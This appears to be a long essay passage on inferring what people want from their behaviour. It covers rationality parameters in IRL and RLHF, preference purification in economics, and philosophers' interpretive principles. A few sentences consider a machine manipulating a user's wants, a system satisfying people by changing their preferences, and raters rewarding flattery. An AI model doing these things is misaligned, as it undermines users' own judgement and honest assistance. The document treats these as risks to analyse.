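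In simulations of people who make systematic errors, fitting $\beta$ helped when they were short-sighted or paid attention mainly to the most intense moments, although an observer who knew the actual bias often did much better. Fitting did not help with optimists, who overestimate the chance of good outcomes, and the best value of $\beta$ for them changed from one goal to another. For extremely short-sighted people, the best value hardly changed between goals and the formula fitted their behaviour closely. Inference still fell short because every candidate reward fitted about equally well, so a $\beta$ that carries over between goals does not guarantee finding the right reward.

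### A separate beta for every rating

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* gives each comparison its own rationality parameter $\beta$. A single $\beta$ cannot correct an error that most raters make, for the same reason that it could not explain someone who hits snooze but wants to be up.

The researchers took questions designed to trigger known biases and turned each into a choice between a correct answer and a biased one. In one classic question, people read about a former student activist and decide which is more probable, that she is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and a feminist. Many choose the second, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. The researchers simulated the ratings rather than collecting them from people, and by default they marked the biased answer as preferred three times as often as the correct one.

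A language model then judged each rating and estimated the probability $D$ that the preferred answer reflected a bias. The formula for $\beta$ was

$$\beta = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(\theta - D)}}$$

$\theta$ is the level of suspicion at which $\beta$ falls to one half, and $k$ sets how sharply it falls. For example, if $\theta$ is 0.5 and $k$ is 10, a rating with a $D$ of 0.2 gets a $\beta$ of 0.95, and one with a $D$ of 0.8 gets 0.05. The method reduces the influence of suspicious ratings but never reverses them.

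How large the difference must be follows from the training objective. Let $d$ be how much higher the biased answer scores than the correct one, let $b$ be the $\beta$ of each biased rating and $g$ that of the correct rating. With three biased ratings for every correct one, training looks for the $d$ that maximises

$$3 \ln \sigma(b\,d) + \ln \sigma(-g\,d)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The slope at $d = 0$ is $(3b - g)/2$, so the correct answer comes out ahead only if $g$ is more than three times $b$. With five biased ratings for each correct one, it would have to be more than five times as large.

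The researchers trained a scoring model on these weighted ratings and used it to train a language model. The table shows how often the language model answered correctly on 2,900 test questions from the larger of two datasets.

| Biased ratings for each correct one | Correct answers with $\beta$ fixed at 1 | Correct answers with a separate $\beta$ for each rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
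| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Before this training, the language model answered 42.4% of questions correctly. With three biased ratings for each correct one, fixed values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 and random values all did about as badly as 1. The pattern was similar on the smaller dataset, with 49.2% correct against 9% to 10%. That dataset had only 21 test questions, and the improvement of 8.3 percentage points over the untrained model was not statistically significant.

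These large gains depend on knowing which answers are mistakes. The researchers chose $\theta$ and $k$ using questions with known answers, and expect that other datasets or groups of raters may need different settings. On the larger dataset, they also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find where the judge was systematically wrong, and reversed its verdicts there. The judge was right more than 85% of the time on 21 kinds of bias, and accuracy on all of them rose by more than 80 points compared with a fixed $\beta$. Accuracy rose by at most one point on four kinds where the judge was right less than 55% of the time. The method carried over to new material to some extent. After training on the smaller dataset, the language model correctly answered 44.3% of the larger dataset's questions about anchoring, compared with 37.7% without the training.

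This $\beta$ no longer describes the rater. A $\beta$ near 0 means that someone chooses at random, but the simulated raters preferred the biased answer three times out of four. Lowering $\beta$ works because it makes the system ignore them. The judge contains the theory of human error and could check it against questions with right answers, but no such answers are available for when the snoozer ought to get up.

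### What people click on and what they want

Kleinberg and colleagues argue that platform designers who only want to please their users can still make them worse off. Their example is a party guest who empties the bowl of crisps in front of him. The host could conclude that he loves crisps and refill it, but the guest may be hoping that somebody will take it away. They also cite experiments in which people induced to stay off social media did not appear less happy, and some appeared happier. This is only indirect evidence that time spent is a poor measure of benefit, because the experiments tested the effect of using the platforms, not the effect of how the platforms chose what to show.

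Their own contribution is a mathematical model. A user has an impulsive part and a considered part, and sees one item after another.

- After each item, there is a probability $p$ that the item appeals to the impulsive part. If it does, she moves on to the next item without thinking.
- If it does not, the considered part decides whether to stay.
- Each item is worth $v$ to the considered part until she has had enough. After each item, the probability that she still wants more is $q$.
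- Every item also costs her $W$, the value of what she could have been doing instead.

The considered part knows all this, and opens the app only if it expects the visit to be worthwhile. On average, she sees $1/(1-q)$ items that she values, followed by $p/(1-p)$ that she sees only because she can't stop. The model therefore implies

$$\text{items per visit} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p} \qquad\qquad \text{net benefit} = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{W\,p}{1-p}$$

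The table gives an example with invented numbers, in which $v$ is 2 and $W$ is 1.

| Feed | $p$ | $q$ | Items per visit | Net benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original | 0.5 | 0.9 | 11 | 9 |
| One that stays interesting for longer | 0.5 | 0.95 | 21 | 19 |
| One that is harder to put down | 0.9 | 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| One that is harder still to put down | 0.95 | 0.9 | 29, if she opened it | −9, so she does not open it |

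The second and third feeds both nearly double the length of a visit, but the second doubles her benefit while the third removes most of it. A platform that measured only time spent would count both as successes. If it kept changing the feed in the same direction as the third, visits would get longer until she suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

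An observer could not distinguish the two feeds with any value of $\beta$, because under the formula a high chance of staying implies a high value of staying. An observer can do better by treating some choices as more considered than others. In the model, her considered part always decides whether to open the app, so her visits show that she expects some benefit, though not how much. Kleinberg and colleagues also suggest that platforms collect small amounts of other data to learn how their content affects people. They treat the considered part's preferences as the user's actual ones, a normative assumption that does not follow from the model.

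### Routes at the scale of Google Maps

Travel is easier to learn from than most human behaviour because the destination is usually known, the road network limits the options, and a great many trips are recorded. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes a system that learned from 110 million trips. Its recommended route exactly matched the driver's route in about 50% of trips, compared with 43% for routes chosen using travel times plus penalties that engineers had set by hand, a relative gain of 15.9%. For mopeds and scooters, which the researchers tested only in a smaller set of cities, the gain was 24.1%.

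The study also compared different assumptions about drivers. The table shows the percentage of driving routes matched exactly in nine test cities.

| Assumed driver | Simple weighted sum of road features | Neural network plus a separate term for every road segment |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the best route | 42.4 | 46.8 |
| Boltzmann-rational: noisy at each turn, judging it by the best route from there | 45.2 | 49.9 |
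| Entropy-maximising: noisy over all possible routes | 45.2 | 50.1 |
| Noisy for a limited distance, then takes the best route | 45.5 | 50.3 |

Allowing for noise raised accuracy by about three percentage points. The kind of noise made almost no difference, although Boltzmann rationality and entropy maximisation can lead to different conclusions about what a person wants. The more flexible reward raised accuracy by four or five points. These results support modelling choices on the road as noisy rather than perfect, but give little reason to prefer one theory of noise to another.

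Parts of the flexible reward have nothing to do with what drivers want. In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private because it had a gate, but the gate was never closed and drivers used the road. The system gave that segment a large positive reward, which cancelled the map's error. This helped navigation, but someone who read the rewards as preferences would wrongly conclude that drivers in Nottingham strongly prefer to go through that gate. The researchers acknowledge that the system will inevitably learn some rewards that don't reflect what users want.

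The system has a separate reward model for each region, and each predicted routes less well outside its own region. The researchers attribute the drop to local preferences, though local road conditions and map errors could also contribute. All the trips came from people using navigation, so the data partly reflect how readily people follow directions.

*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026), a review of research on routes and daily activities, gives the example of a parent who takes a child to school, drives to work and avoids a road with a new toll. She may be sensitive to the price, have a school deadline, lack access to a suitable vehicle, have incomplete information, or be avoiding congestion caused by other drivers. The GPS record may also have a gap. A flexible reward model can fit all six explanations. Similarly, an apparent preference for staying at home may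 reflect childcare or the lack of a bus.

The proposed remedy is to model four things separately: what is physically possible, what the traveller wants, how she chooses, and how her trip was recorded. A closed road should then be excluded from her options rather than given a large penalty, which would still leave an impossible route available. Separating these parts requires other evidence, such as surveys, timetables and records of which vehicles a household owns.

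Researchers who study route choice have also had to modify the exponential formula. Suppose a driver is indifferent between a motorway and a back road, and takes each half the time. If the back road has two versions that differ by one side street, the formula gives each of the three routes a probability of one third, so it wrongly predicts that she takes the back road two thirds of the time. Tran and colleagues list several corrections for overlapping routes. A researcher who used the uncorrected formula would underestimate how much drivers like neighbourhoods with many small streets, because the formula would match the driver's actual choices only if the back road had a lower reward.

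Evidence that travel rewards carry over is limited. In a study of Shanghai taxis by Zhao and Liang (2023), a learned reward predicted routes to destinations left out of the training data. Tran and colleagues note that this doesn't show the reward would hold in another city or under a new policy, and they describe the evidence as thin for transfer between road networks and for responses to real changes such as tolls. Researchers have studied daily activities less than routes, and activities are harder to model because people's goals, the time they spend and their household obligations interact.

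### A shared form or a shared convenience

One reading of these results is that applications can share the form of the planner and fit its parameters locally. The study with seven people supports this, since a $\beta$ fitted on some goals carried over to another. The driving results also support it, because noisy planners beat a perfect one whichever reward the researchers used. The shared assumptions would then include the exponential formula, and each application would add its own $\beta$, options and translations.

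The four uses differ in more than their parameters. The simulated raters and the impulsive user err in a consistent direction, which no positive $\beta$ can represent. Researchers had to add a judge that recognises biases to correct the ratings, and Kleinberg and colleagues had to add a second decision-maker to explain the long visits.

The formula also doesn't settle whether an unlikely choice is a mistake or has reasons the observer can't see. Tran and colleagues add that the modeller may have put the randomness in on purpose, and that these readings lead to different predictions when conditions change. A driver who takes the slower of two roads on 27% of mornings may be dropping off a parcel, in which case a navigation system should not interrupt her, or she may not be paying attention, in which case it should alert her. Economists who study travel usually assume that such choices have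 reasons, while the method for correcting ratings assumes that suspicious choices are errors. Engineers in the two fields can therefore use the same equation but disagree about whether to respect an unusual choice.

Where a machine is supposed to improve on what people do, the evidence therefore better fits the second reading, that the common form is a convenience that hides different errors. Where the machine only has to reproduce people's usual choices, as a route planner mostly does, the common form with local parameters is good enough. A stronger test would follow the same people across uses, with goals the researchers know, and compare the direction of their errors as well as the amount of noise. The seven-person study comes closest, but it compared two kinds of feedback within a single game.

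## Arguments over who may decide what counts as a mistake

An unusual choice may be a mistake, or the person may have had reasons that nobody recorded. More data on people's choices would not settle which is true, because both assumptions can fit the same data. Anyone who wants a shared assumption about mistakes therefore has to justify it some other way and decide whose judgement counts.

### From "is" to "ought"

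Armstrong and Mindermann read their impossibility result as a case of the is-ought problem, which goes back to the philosopher David Hume. Hume argued that a description of how things are can't establish how they ought to be without some further premise. In this version, behaviour is the "is" and the reward function is the "ought". The same point has a form in probability. To judge how well a reward function $R$ explains a policy $\pi$, an observer has to average over the planners $p$ that the person might have:

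$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_{p} P(\pi \mid R, p)\,P(p)$$

The observer must supply $P(p)$, the probability of each planner, before seeing any behaviour. Suppose the snoozer has one of two planners. The first does what she wants on 90% of mornings, and the second keeps her in bed on 90% of mornings whatever she wants. Let $q$ be the observer's initial probability for the second. If she snoozes nine times out of ten for years, the record favours "she wants the sleep" over "she wants to be up" by a ratio that approaches $1/q$. That limit is 100 to 1 if $q$ is 1%, but only 2 to 1 if $q$ is 50%.

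The comparison with Hume is only partly right. What the snoozer wants might be a hidden but ordinary fact about her, and scientists often infer hidden facts with the help of assumptions. Hume's gap applies instead to what a machine ought to do about the processes that keep her in bed. Somebody could know all of those processes and still not know which ones the machine should serve or correct.

Armstrong's three-button example in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* is about this second question. An agent starts by pressing button 0 and switches between buttons 0 and 1 each time an outsider presses button X. That is its complete program, and at least three reward functions fit it. The agent may want to press button 0, in which case X is like coercive brain surgery. It may want to press button 1, in which case X frees it from an annoying social obligation. Or X may change which button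 it enjoys. A pill that made the snoozer get out of bed at six would raise the same question.

The example is weaker than it looks, because such a simple agent may not want anything, and people are far more complex internally. But Armstrong raises the same doubt about people, asking what justifies calling anchoring a bias rather than an odd reward function. One shopper pays more for better chocolate, and another pays more after hearing a high number. Both are responding to something, but we count only the taste as a reason, which Armstrong considers a judgement rather than a discovery.

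Almost everybody makes the same judgement about anchoring, so it's easy to miss that judgement there. It is easier to see in a coffee mug experiment that *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) takes from behavioural economics. Students who had just received a mug wanted a median of \$7.12 to part with it, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued it at \$3.12. Hardly anyone thinks that owning a mug for a few minutes is a good reason to value it twice as much. But the data don't show whether \$7.12 is too high or \$3.12 is too low.

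Some mistakes are much less controversial. Infante and colleagues mention households that buy energy from an expensive supplier when competitors sell exactly the same product for less. To call this a mistake, we only need to assume that people would rather pay less, because prices rank the options independently of anyone's opinion, while no such ranking exists for a choice like whether to get up at six.

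### Whether the brain draws the line

Someone might object that goals and planning are separate parts of the brain, which science will find as it found the heart and the lungs. Some evidence supports such a division. In a 1982 experiment, the psychologist Christopher Adams trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then put them off the pellets by pairing the pellets with a drug that causes nausea. Rats that had earned 100 pellets now pressed less, but rats that had earned 500 carried on. The first group seem to have been pressing to get pellets and the second out of habit, a distinction Adams could draw without deciding what a rat ought to want.

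The effect is harder to produce in people. In 2018, Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to create habits through extra training. Still, one can imagine a similar test for the snoozer. If she hits the button just as often when the heating is off and the bed is cold, she is probably not doing it for comfort.

Results like this could rule out many planners that behaviour alone cannot. They would not decide what counts as a mistake, because the distinction between habits and goals doesn't match the distinction between mistakes and what people value. A nurse who washes her hands without thinking is acting from habit, but she would defend the habit if asked. A man who carefully plans a revenge he later regrets is pursuing a goal. A machine that served goals and corrected habits would try to correct the nurse's handwashing and help the man take revenge.

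### Charity as a prior

Philosophers of language met a similar puzzle. Knowing what a stranger believes helps us work out what his words mean, but most of the evidence about his beliefs is in his words. Donald Davidson's solution, in essays from the 1970s, was the principle of charity. The interpreter assumes that the stranger's beliefs are mostly true and consistent, by the interpreter's own standards. Davidson thought this assumption was necessary because, if we took most of somebody's beliefs to be false, we could no longer tell what those beliefs were about.

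David Lewis's "Radical Interpretation" (1974) is closer to IRL. Lewis imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl and have to work out his beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words. One of Lewis's principles is that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. Another, Lewis's version of charity, is that Karl believes and desires what he ought to, which Lewis takes to be roughly what we would believe and desire in his place. On this principle, Karl's upbringing and evidence may have given him different beliefs and desires from ours, but he shares our basic values and our way of learning from experience.

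Lewis also considered the possibility that all the known principles might still allow two quite different and equally perfect accounts of Karl. He was convinced that this would only prove we hadn't yet found all the principles. Armstrong and Mindermann's search for normative assumptions could be a search for the missing principles, though Lewis's conviction doesn't guarantee that they exist.

Daniel Dennett's intentional stance requires less. We treat something as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. This is justified as long as the predictions are good and we have no better way to make them. In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett accepted that two interpreters could find different patterns in one person, each treating as noise some of what the other treats as pattern, and that no deeper fact would settle which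 of them is right. Armstrong takes a similar view of planners and rewards, but he wants to use the stance to identify preferences that a machine can satisfy.

| Philosopher | What an observer would assume in advance | What it implies about the snoozer |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Her beliefs are mostly true | She probably knows what time it is, so misjudging the time is the least likely reading |
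| Lewis | Her wants give her good reasons to act as she does, and they resemble what the observer would want in her place | The first half favours sleep, and the second favours whatever the observer would want after a night like hers |
| Dennett | She has the wants that a person in her situation should have, and acts sensibly on them | Whichever wants best predict the rest of her day as well as her morning |

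Treated as priors, these assumptions come close to three of the seven candidates: that the observer knows what people believe, that people do better than chance, and that they share basic values. Philosophy adds a possible justification, which is that without some such assumptions we couldn't treat anybody as having wants at all. This is a good argument against the theory that the snoozer wants nothing, or wants the opposite of everything she does. It helps much less in deciding whether she wants the sleep or is giving in, since she would make sense as a person either way.

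*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* defends resource rationality on similar grounds, preferring it to simplicity partly because it offers a way to interpret people as rational while making allowances for their mistakes. The paper also gives more weight to decisions made after longer thought, which would favour the snoozer's plan at ten in the evening over her choice at six. It suggests that such a prior may avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. That depends on somebody first fixing how heavily the effort of thinking counts, because any behaviour can be excused as rational if this is left open.

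### Where charity goes wrong

Charity works badly for people with bad aims. Suppose a man gives a rival the wrong directions to a job interview. An observer thinks that 95% of people in his place would want to help, that helpful people get directions wrong 5% of the time, and that saboteurs always give wrong ones. After one wrong answer, the chance that the man meant well is still 49%, but after two it is under 5%. Evidence can therefore overturn charity when the observer uses it as a prior. If the observer instead treats it as a rule that people want what they should, no number of wrong answers will overturn it, and the observer will keep blaming them on a poor sense of direction.

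Lewis's phrase "what he ought to desire" makes this error easy, because it can mean either what Karl would probably want or what it would be good for him to want. A machine might do less damage if it assumed the saboteur was kind. But it would then be acting on its designers' morality while reporting that it had learned his wishes.

A firm habit that somebody disowns causes a different difficulty. A man might bite his nails whenever he reads, but paint them every Sunday with a bitter varnish. If we assume that his actions make sense, the biting suggests that he enjoys it and the varnish suggests that he wants to stop. That assumption gives us no reason to favor either action. Most of us give more weight to the varnish, perhaps because we would rather have unbitten nails, or because applying it takes more thought than biting. The first reason charitably assumes that he shares our values, and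 the second assumes that more deliberate actions are better evidence of his. The two reasons agree here, but they would conflict if somebody carefully planned a crash diet.

### What economists tried

Economists were trying to work out what makes people better off long before anyone wanted to give that information to a machine. According to Kőszegi and Rabin in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, they traditionally observed people's choices and assumed complete rationality. When experiments made that assumption hard to keep, many economists began to treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without those mistakes. Critics and some supporters call this approach preference purification.

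Kőszegi and Rabin's method uses bets to identify mistaken beliefs, on the assumption that people prefer more money to less. If a person's bets imply a probability that differs from the real frequency, they reveal a mistake, and the economist works out what the person would have chosen with correct beliefs. In *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, a man who has just seen six heads in a row arranges to get blueberries if the next toss is tails and huckleberries if it is heads. After six tails he does the reverse. If he believes that a run of heads makes tails more likely, which is the gambler's fallacy, he is putting blueberries on the outcome he expects, so he prefers them. But if he just likes to bet on change, his choices don't show which berry he prefers.

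Bernheim and Rangel try to avoid theories of the mind. They separate the objects a person chooses between from the "ancillary conditions" of the choice, such as the time of day or the order of a menu. *Toward Choice-Theoretic Foundations for Behavioral Welfare Economics* points out that standard economics assumes these conditions make no difference. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel 2008) instead proposes a strict test in which one option ranks above another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. Under weak conditions the resulting ranking has no cycles, and no other criterion that never overrules a choice ranks more pairs of options. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* defends this approach on the grounds that it doesn't depend on claims about people's underlying objectives that may be impossible to verify.

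### Joe's lunch

Both methods and the main criticism of them apply to one well-known case. Joe eats in a cafeteria where he takes whichever dessert, cake or fruit, is at the front of the counter. The director wants to arrange the counter so that Joe gets the dessert he really prefers.

Kőszegi and Rabin's method would first check Joe's beliefs. Suppose his bets show that he thinks the dessert at the front is fresh with a probability of 90% and the one at the back with a probability of 10%, when the true figure is 50% for both. Stale desserts are worthless to him. He would pay up to \$3.20 extra to have the cake when it is at the front, and up to \$2.40 extra to have the fruit when that is at the front. If fresh cake is worth $c$ and fresh fruit $f$, then

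$$0.9c - 0.1f = 3.20 \qquad\qquad 0.9f - 0.1c = 2.40$$

which gives $c = 3.90$ and $f = 3.10$. With correct beliefs, the cake would be worth \$1.95 to him and the fruit \$1.55, so the director should put the cake at the front.

With these invented numbers, Joe is an easy case because he has a false belief to correct. If his bets showed that he knew the desserts were equally fresh, and he just took whichever caught his eye, the method would find no mistake in his beliefs. The director could take the 80-cent difference between the two premiums as a sign that he likes cake better, but only by assuming that the position adds the same amount to either dessert.

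For Bernheim and Rangel, the desserts are the objects and their positions are an ancillary condition. Joe sometimes takes the cake when he could have had the fruit, and sometimes takes the fruit when he could have had the cake, so neither ranks above the other. If he never takes the old sandwich when cake or fruit is available, both desserts rank above the sandwich. The director therefore learns not to offer Joe only sandwiches, but learns nothing about the order of the desserts.

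Bernheim and Rangel let her go further by discarding choices people make when something impairs their attention or their ability to process information. Suppose the fruit is in shadow whenever the cake is at the front. If she discards those days, Joe always takes the fruit, so fruit ranks first. But if she decides instead that the bright display dazzles him on the other days and discards those, cake ranks first. The snoozer chooses an early start at ten in the evening but chooses to stay in bed at six in the morning, so somebody has to decide whether sleepiness impairs the morning choice or ambition impairs the evening one.

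Infante and colleagues doubt that there is a preference to find. They imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes and feelings but perfect attention, information, intelligence and self-control. He knows exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and how much the fruit would benefit his health, but these facts may not determine one right choice. If they don't, he may as well follow the same inclination as Joe and take whatever is at the front. His choices would then still depend on how the food is arranged on the counter, even though he has made no error of reasoning.

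### The rational agent inside

In their view, purification pictures a human being as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell. It uses psychology to explain the mistakes but leaves the rational agent unexplained. They also reject the idea that this agent could be the slow, reflective system in popular accounts that divide the mind into a fast, automatic system and a slow, reflective one. The reflective system evolved later and seems to have developed to help the automatic one with difficult problems, so there is no particular reason to expect it to have a complete set of preferences of its own.

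This applies directly to IRL, because a model made of a planner and a reward function has the same structure. The planner contains all the mistakes, and the reward function corresponds to what the inner agent wants. An algorithm that must assign one reward to cake and one to fruit will do so whether or not Joe has any preference between them.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden had criticised several defences of purification, including one by the philosopher Daniel Hausman, who wrote a reply. In *On the Econ within* (2016), they acknowledge that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they attacked. *The Econ within or the Econ above* offers another defence, which distinguishes rational procedures from rational structure. A person can fall short of structural rationality simply because her attitudes don't fit together, and no inner agent has to know how they should. This answers the charge of bad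 psychology, but it gives the director no basis for choosing between "always cake" and "always fruit", which are equally coherent.

*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* presents an impossibility result and finds that approaches differ mainly in which of two principles they rely on. One is that what is good for a person shouldn't vary with the context, and the other is consumer sovereignty, which makes the consumer the authority. Thoma (2020) considers the critique powerful and asks how economists can still avoid paternalism when people's choices conflict.

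Infante and colleagues propose a more modest alternative, which they call "regularisation". An economist may adjust somebody's inconsistent choices to fit a model, just as a study of unemployment may have to assign one address to a person with two homes. This is acceptable as long as nobody claims that the result is the truth about the person. An IRL system could do the same, but its designers would then have to describe the reward function as their own simplification of the snoozer, which is a weaker basis for overruling her.

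### Wide agreement

One justification for a shared assumption is that nearly everyone accepts it. This argument has some merit when those who accept the assumption include the people it is used to judge. Surveys have found such agreement about which kinds of behaviour are good, but less about how to trade them off.

Agreement among the judges alone is a much weaker basis for calling something a mistake. The American Psychiatric Association classified homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973, when its board voted to remove it, though nothing had changed in the people concerned. In a referendum the following year, 58% of the members who voted supported the board. An observer who adopted American psychiatrists' theory of error in 1970 would have treated millions of people's love lives as a malfunction.

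Agreement among labelers can also hide the fact that the result depends on who was asked. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* warns that if most people who label harmful text don't notice certain insults, a system that weights every label equally will learn to overlook them too.

### Endorsement by the person judged

It seems fairer to let people decide what counts as their own mistake. The statistician Leonard Savage is the classic example, because he convicted himself. He considered two pairs of gambles devised by Maurice Allais:

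- In the first pair, he could have \$500,000 for certain, or a 10% chance of \$2.5 million with an 89% chance of \$500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing.
- In the second, he could have an 11% chance of \$500,000 or a 10% chance of \$2.5 million.

Like many people, Savage took the certain \$500,000 in the first pair and the chance of \$2.5 million in the second. Together, these choices violate his own theory. If getting nothing is worth 0, the first choice implies that $0.11\,u(500{,}000)$ is greater than $0.10\,u(2{,}500{,}000)$, where $u$ is how much he values the money, and the second implies the reverse.

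Savage then imagined a lottery with 100 tickets. Only 11 tickets affected either decision, and their prizes were the same in both. He asked himself whether he would exchange \$500,000 for a 10-to-1 chance of \$2.5 million. He found that he would not, so he reversed his second choice and felt that he had corrected an error.

Infante and colleagues accept that Savage was entitled to reverse one of his two choices, but they see no reason to think this was the only correct outcome. He used a third intuition to overrule one of the first two. Another person could reflect just as carefully and keep both choices, deciding that certainty is worth giving up some expected winnings. Savage's endorsement of the change is good evidence of what he wanted after reflection, but it doesn't make the original choice a mistake for anyone else.

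For a machine that serves one person, that person's own endorsement is still the most attractive ground for deciding what counts as a mistake. It handles the nail-biter well, since he disowns the biting himself. It fails when people endorse something only because they have never had an alternative, and it doesn't protect others from a bully who is proud of his bullying. It also needs a rule about timing, because the snoozer may endorse one thing at noon and another at six, and she can't settle which endorsement counts without giving yet another.

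### Success in prediction

Scientists usually justify an assumption by how well it predicts. Kőszegi and Rabin use this argument to favour the gambler's fallacy as an explanation of how people bet on coin flips. The fallacy also explains behaviour in other settings, whereas a taste for betting on change seems to have been invented to explain the coin bets. This is a fair reason to prefer the fallacy, because a false belief has consequences wherever the belief matters, and an observer can look for them.

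Prediction helps less when the supposed error is not a false belief. Infante and colleagues discuss a method for choosing an unconscious patient's treatment from answers the patient once gave to hypothetical questions. The method fits a model in which people distort probabilities, so that the step from 99% to 100% counts for more than the step from 10% to 11%. It then removes the distortion and treats what is left as the patient's real preferences. The model predicts choices like Savage's better than the standard theory does. But people who make these choices have just read the correct probabilities and would repeat them accurately if asked. They choose *as if* they had false beliefs, but they may have none and simply care about certainty.

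An assumption about human planning that predicts behaviour badly is probably false. But good predictions can't establish that an assumption is true, because reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward leaves the predicted behaviour exactly the same.

### Low harm if wrong

Engineers might instead choose the assumption that would do the least damage if it were false. Armstrong and Mindermann lean this way when they say that staying close to agnostic is desirable in some settings, because a wrong model of what people want can lead to highly confident but disastrous decisions.

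This argument requires a measure of harm, even though it doesn't require anyone to know the truth about the snoozer. Whether losing sleep or losing the morning harms her depends on which she wants, so an engineer who compares the two is already using a theory of what is good for her. The argument works best for outcomes that are harmful on every plausible reading, such as deleting a student's draft or getting the snoozer fired. It gives stronger support for forbidding those outcomes than for any positive account of what she wants.

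### Whether preferences are the right target

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* objects to the goal of recovering a person's preferences. A preference ranks one thing above another without giving the reasons for the ranking. The paper proposes that people evaluate their options by several standards, then weigh the standards against each other if they can, and then decide. The paper's example of a case where they can't is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. Somebody might prefer neither option and still not think them equally good.

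The snoozer may be in this position on a smaller scale. She cares about rest and about her plans, but may never have worked out how much of one she would give up for the other. If so, she forms a preference each morning, influenced by the alarm clock, rather than acting on a hidden one she already had. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes this point about AI systems generally. People have preferences at several levels and over different periods, and partly construct them while using the system, so it is unclear which level should have authority. A system could also satisfy people perfectly by changing what they want.

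*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* itself limits the objection. It accepts reward functions for narrow tasks, such as buying groceries or planning a journey, where people are usually willing to trade one value against another.

For general assistants, the paper recommends norms that suit the role and that everyone with a stake has negotiated. A good assistant admits when it doesn't know what someone wants, doesn't pretend that hard choices are easy, and refuses to harm others. Hotel wake-up calls already work this way. A receptionist calls at six because the guest requested it, without asking whether his deepest wish is to be up, and she leaves him alone if he tells her to.

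Defenders of preference learning have at least three replies. The first is that an assistant following the norms of its role still has to infer preferences. The paper accepts that the assistant must learn what each user prefers, and a receptionist whose guest left no instructions has to guess. The second is that engineers would learn the norms from human judgements, which are behaviour too. If raters call flattering answers helpful, somebody has to decide whether flattery is part of helpfulness or an error by the raters. The third is that IRL could infer several values with no fixed exchange rate between them, instead of a single number. The paper itself suggests such representations, so this reply keeps the method but concedes much of the objection.

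I think the paper's best point, which none of the three addresses, is that the authority to decide what counts as a mistake can come from an agreement about the machine's job.

People can share a rule for what counts as a mistake without sharing a theory of human planning, but the rule still favours somebody. For example, a hotel and its guests can agree on a rule for wake-up calls without agreeing on how sleep works. If a guest asks for a call at six and then wants to stay in bed, ringing only once favours what the guest wants at six, while continuing to ring favours the earlier request.

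### Acting on several assumptions at once

A machine could also keep several readings of a person open and act only where they agree, which is how Bernheim and Rangel's test treats conflicting choices. This is safer than averaging the readings. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example of manipulation, averaging led the machine to make a woman want something easier. A machine that acted only when every reading supported the action would not have manipulated her, because on the likelier reading manipulation was slightly worse for her than honest help.

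The two main readings of the snoozer differ on whether she should be up, but a cautious machine can look for an action that is nearly right under both. The table keeps the earlier values of 3 for staying in bed and either 1 or 5 for an early start, and subtracts an assumed 0.2 for answering a question each evening.

| What the machine does | Loss if she wants the sleep | Loss if she wants to be up |
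|---|---|---|
| Moves the alarm to eight | 0 | 2 |
| Makes snoozing impossible | 2 | 0 |
| Asks her each evening and enforces the answer | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Asking looks best only if her evening answers are right. If she wants the sleep and says "six" because it sounds disciplined, enforcing her answer leaves her 2.2 worse off, the largest loss in the table. The machine could protect her from this by letting her cancel in the morning, but that would also let a woman who does want to get up at six give in and stay in bed.

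Caution can also do harm. If the machine leaves the alarm as it is because the readings conflict, a woman who wants to be up loses 2 units every morning she snoozes, just as she would if the machine had decided that she wanted the sleep. The machine also can't consider every reading. Any reward fits her behaviour when paired with some planner, so for anything the machine might do, there is a reading on which she would hate it. Somebody first has to choose which readings to consider, and needs grounds for excluding the rest.
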